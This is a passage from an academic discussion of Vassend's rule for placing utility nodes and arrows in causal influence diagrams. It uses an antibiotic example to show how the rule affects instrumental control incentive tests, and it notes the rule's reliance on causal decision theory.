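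Vassend proposes a rule for which utility nodes to draw and what affects them, based on the idea that causes get their value from their effects. Suppose an antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, and a risk factor makes the reaction more likely. Once we know whether the patient got relief and whether they had the reaction, the risk factor should not change how good it was to give the drug. In general, once a variable's direct effects are known, its value should not depend on anything else except its causes.

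To build the diagram, Vassend creates a utility node for each variable that has value of its own, and draws arrows to the node from that variable and all its direct effects. This can change the result of a graphical incentive test. Suppose relief from symptoms leads the patient to cancel a follow-up appointment, and nobody cares about the appointment. Vassend's procedure still draws an arrow from the cancellation to the utility node for relief. A path then runs from the drug through the cancellation to a utility node, so the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on the cancellation. It would not allow one if the modeller drew only the arrows that made a difference to utility.

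Vassend also explicitly assumes causal decision theory in one justification of the rule. The assumption is that the value of an intervention depends only on its effects, and on other variables only as far as they influence those effects. An evidential decision theorist could reject this premise. That would undermine this justification but would not show that the rule is wrong, because Vassend presents the premise as part of a set of sufficient conditions and does not claim that they are necessary.
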